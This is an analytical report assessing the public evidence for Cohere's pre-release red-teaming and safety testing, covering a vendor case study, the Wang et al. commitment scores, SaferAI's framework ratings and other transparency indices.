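The most promising evidence of outside testing before release comes from Alice, an online-safety vendor formerly called ActiveFence. Alice's *Strengthening Model Safety with Advanced, Multilingual Red Teaming* (2026) describes two services for Cohere. Alice supplies annotated examples of risky prompts, which Cohere uses to train and evaluate its models. Its experts also red-team "specific features and model releases" by imitating malicious users.

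The phrase "model releases" could mean models Cohere is about to release or has just released. Alice says its work helps Cohere release models faster, which makes testing before release more likely, since a test after launch couldn't speed up that launch. But Alice's risky prompts could also explain the faster releases, even if some of the red-teaming came later.

Goldfarb-Tarrant confirms the partnership in several quotations on the page. She calls Alice "one of our main streams of data that we use for safety evaluation" and says it lets Cohere release models "more quickly and safely". She doesn't mention red-teaming in any of them, so the claim that Alice attacked the models rests on Alice's own description. Cohere doesn't name Alice in its framework. The Command A report credits unnamed outside vendors with helping to label training data, which fits Alice's data service better than its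 red-teaming.

The case study is also older than the date on its page, 6 October 2026. Elsewhere on its site, Alice dates the case study to 18 February 2026, and almost the same text was online by September 2025 as ActiveFence's *Accelerating AI model safety releases*. The "several major models" that Cohere had "recently" released therefore can't include Command A+, which came out in May 2026. Alice may have tested that model too, but the case study isn't evidence that it did.

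Alice names misinformation, hate speech, child sexual abuse material, suicide and self-harm among the dangers, and stresses languages that ordinary detection systems don't cover. It also mentions "sophisticated attacks", which may include cyberattacks. It does not mention CBRN risks or self-replication.

The case study's only figure is a 38% reduction in "time to mitigation" within three months, which suggests that Cohere dealt with problems faster. But Alice doesn't give the original time, the number of problems or how serious they were. It also doesn't name a model, say how many experts attacked it or publish what they found.

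## How independent researchers scored Cohere

Most accounts of Cohere's testing come from Cohere or from companies that worked with it. The fullest outside assessment is an October 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford. They gave Cohere 13 of 30 possible points for keeping its White House commitments, and one of three for red-teaming.

### How the scoring worked

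The team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using wording from the White House text. The three on red-teaming measure whether a company's own staff attack its models, whether outsiders do, and whether the testing covers all the listed risks. The two researchers who scored the 16 companies initially agreed on 363 of 480 decisions (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

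The researchers gave a company a mark for each part of the pledge only if its own public documents showed that it had met that part. They read model cards, technical reports, policies and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to find more. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company controlled its own score, and counted only information gathered by 31 December 2024. They judged Command R+ as Cohere's flagship model.

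A zero means that Wang and colleagues didn't find enough public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, though this is less likely for the indicators on public reporting, where the promise was to publish.

### Cohere's marks

Cohere earned one of three marks for red-teaming (33%), close to the average of 35%. Anthropic and OpenAI earned all three, while six companies earned none. Cohere did slightly better than its own group, the eight companies that signed in September 2023, which averaged 21%.

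Cohere earned the mark for external red-teaming by taking part in the public challenge at DEF CON in August 2023. For internal red-teaming and coverage of the listed risks, the researchers wrote "No relevant evidence found."

Cohere scored 13 marks (43%) and ranked tenth of the 16 companies, whose average was 52%. Four of its marks were for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which the team awarded automatically to companies whose flagship models produce neither. Without those four indicators, Cohere scored 9 out of 26, or 35%.

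Cohere did better on public reporting, earning five marks out of seven. One was for publishing its results on the bias benchmark BOLD, which the team accepted as a report on societal risks. Cohere missed the two marks for reporting safety evaluations and adversarial testing. The team rightly decided that BOLD was not adversarial testing of whether a model was fit to deploy.

The team's refusal of the other mark is easier to dispute. Its criteria for safety evaluations require tests for severe risks "such as CBRN and child safety", and Cohere had reported only on toxicity and bias. A company could therefore lose this mark for withholding dangerous-capability results, even though the pledge allows that. But Cohere's model card doesn't mention any withheld results, so this is more a weakness in the criterion than a defence of Cohere.

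### The mark for external testing is too generous

The indicator concerns red-teaming for "all major public releases of new models within scope". The DEF CON challenge took place before Cohere had signed the pledge or released any flagship model the pledge covers, so it does not show whether anyone red-teamed those models.

The mark also seems inconsistent with the team's rule of counting only what companies disclose themselves, because the team cites a page from Humane Intelligence, which helped organise the challenge. But the challenge was a structured exercise devoted to red-teaming by outsiders, which is part of what the criterion requires.

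Stability AI, which makes image generators, received the same score for taking part in the same event. Google and Meta also took part, but the team cited other outside testing of their models as well. Google, for example, had said that independent groups tested its Gemini models.

The comparison with IBM raises the most doubt about Cohere's score. IBM had an outside company red-team its Granite models, but the researchers gave it no mark for external red-teaming because IBM didn't explain how the testing worked. IBM also recruited staff volunteers to attack its models, and it earned a mark under public reporting for publishing red-teaming results for Granite 3.0. It still scored zero out of three on red-teaming. IBM had disclosed more about attacks on its flagship than Cohere had about attacks on Command R+, so Cohere's higher red-teaming score is not evidence that it tested more.

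Without the DEF CON mark, Cohere would have scored zero out of three on red-teaming and 12 out of 30 overall.

### The reason for the internal zero is too harsh

The team had some evidence of red-teaming when it wrote that it had found none. Under a different indicator, on sharing information with other companies, it cites Lakera's post about working with Cohere, in which a Cohere security engineer mentions "our red-teaming exercises". Cohere Labs had also published its 2024 paper on red-teaming prompts in several languages before the team's cut-off date.

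The zero is still defensible, though a fairer explanation for it would have been that there was too little evidence. To earn the mark, a company had to distinguish internal from external red-teaming and show that its own testers covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Cohere's engineer described work that involved an outside firm and didn't list the risks covered. Adobe failed to earn the mark for a similar reason. It red-teamed its Firefly image generator internally but didn't make clear which risks it looked for.

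The team applied the criterion less strictly to Microsoft. It gave the company the internal mark for having a red team that looks for "safety and security vulnerabilities" in its latest models, and didn't mention societal risks or national security in explaining the mark.

Cohere may have been unlucky on another indicator too. It runs an invitation-only bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report weaknesses. The team gave Cohere no mark because it had published too little about the bounty, yet Inflection earned one for a closed pilot. The team didn't count bounties as red-teaming, so this doesn't affect Cohere's score on the first commitment. Because the scoring depends on such fine judgments, a difference of one or two marks between companies is hard to interpret.

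### What later documents would change

The cut-off excludes Cohere's February 2025 framework and its March 2025 technical report on Command A. The table gives estimates of how Cohere would score on the most relevant indicators if the team applied the same criteria to Cohere's later flagship models.

| Indicator | Command R+ (actual mark) | Command A (estimate) | Command A+ (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
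| Internal red-teaming | 0 | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| External red-teaming | 1 | Probably 1 | Probably 1 |
| Coverage of listed risks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reporting safety evaluations | 0 | Could go either way | Probably 0 |
| Reporting adversarial testing | 0 | Could go either way | Probably 0 |
| Reporting societal risks | 1 | 1 | Probably 0 |

Cohere states in the framework that it red-teams models during development, so the team could no longer say it had found no evidence of internal red-teaming. That statement might earn Cohere the mark under the standard the team applied to Microsoft, but the standard it applied to Adobe would also require Cohere to show which risks its testers covered.

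Cohere would probably keep its mark for external testing, because the team's method sets no time limit on the DEF CON credit. The framework adds little support because it makes outside testing optional, and Alice's account of its testing doesn't identify a model. If the team required outside testing of each flagship model, all three would probably score zero.

Cohere's score for covering the listed risks would almost certainly stay at zero, because the team required companies to cover all of them. Google lost this mark for leaving out tool use, and Microsoft for leaving out self-replication. Cohere's framework describes no test for self-replication either.

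The Command A report makes the two reporting marks harder to judge. Cohere published results for prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, including on child sexual exploitation, and the criteria list child safety as a severe risk. But the team denied IBM the mark for safety evaluations because its report had no CBRN results, and Cohere's has none either. Apple also published its models' response rates to adversarial prompts but earned neither mark.

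If all three doubtful marks were decided in Cohere's favor and nothing else changed, its total for Command A would rise to 16 out of 30, or 53%. Command A+ could score below the 2024 total. Unless Cohere published safety results for that model outside its launch documents, the company would probably lose even the mark it received for Command R+'s BOLD results.

### SaferAI's rating of the framework

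SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies, including Cohere, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Cohere came last with 8%, Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%.

Several of the criteria bear on testing:

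| Criterion | Cohere | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring models' capabilities through regular, thorough tests | 0% | Anthropic scored highest, at 64% |
| Open-ended red-teaming, to find risks nobody has listed | 0% | No company scored above 10% |
| External audit | 25% | G42 scored highest, at 90% |
| Rules for deciding whether to release a model | 10% | Most companies scored 50% or more |
| Giving priority to severe and likely risks | 75% | The highest score of the 12 |

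Cohere's most damaging score is its zero for monitoring, which covers how often a company tests its models, whether its testers try as hard as a real attacker would, and whether outsiders check or repeat the tests. Its zero for open-ended red-teaming is weak evidence about Cohere in particular, since the whole industry did badly. Its 25% for external audit includes credit for penetration tests, so it overstates Cohere's plans for red-teaming by outsiders.

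Stelling and colleagues also found that Cohere "explicitly rejects" radiological and nuclear risks, as well as self-replication, and gives its reasons. This made Cohere more open than most companies, which left risks out without explaining why. However, the pledge names two of the risks Cohere rejected.

Stelling and colleagues based Cohere's 8% score on its written framework, not on how it tests its models. They left out model cards and research papers, and they marked down optional wording, such as "may", because outsiders can't hold a company to it. They caution that a company with strong private practices can score badly, so Cohere could have come last even if it had red-teamed every model thoroughly.

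SaferAI's criteria also suit some frameworks better than others, because they mainly cover plans to manage catastrophic risks. Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than focusing only on catastrophe, according to METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. This explains part of Cohere's low score but probably not all of it, because Nvidia scored 16%, twice as much. Cohere also ranked last only among companies that had published a framework. Six others, including Mistral and Inflection, had promised one but not published it.

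### Ratings that leave Cohere out

Two well-known series of ratings add almost nothing about Cohere's testing under the pledge. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which inspired Wang's method, scores developers on 100 indicators of openness. Its first edition, published in October 2023, covered 10 developers, including Cohere, and their average score was 37 out of 100, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). The 2023 edition came out a month after Cohere signed the pledge and five months before Command R, so it couldn't show whether Cohere kept the pledge for its new flagship models.

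The index's researchers dropped Cohere from the next edition. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the 13 companies in the December 2025 edition, and Cohere is not among them either.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies on areas that include risk assessment and current harms. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. The institute did not grade Cohere, so the index is not evidence for or against the company's testing. As a result, Command A+, released in May 2026, has no score in either series.
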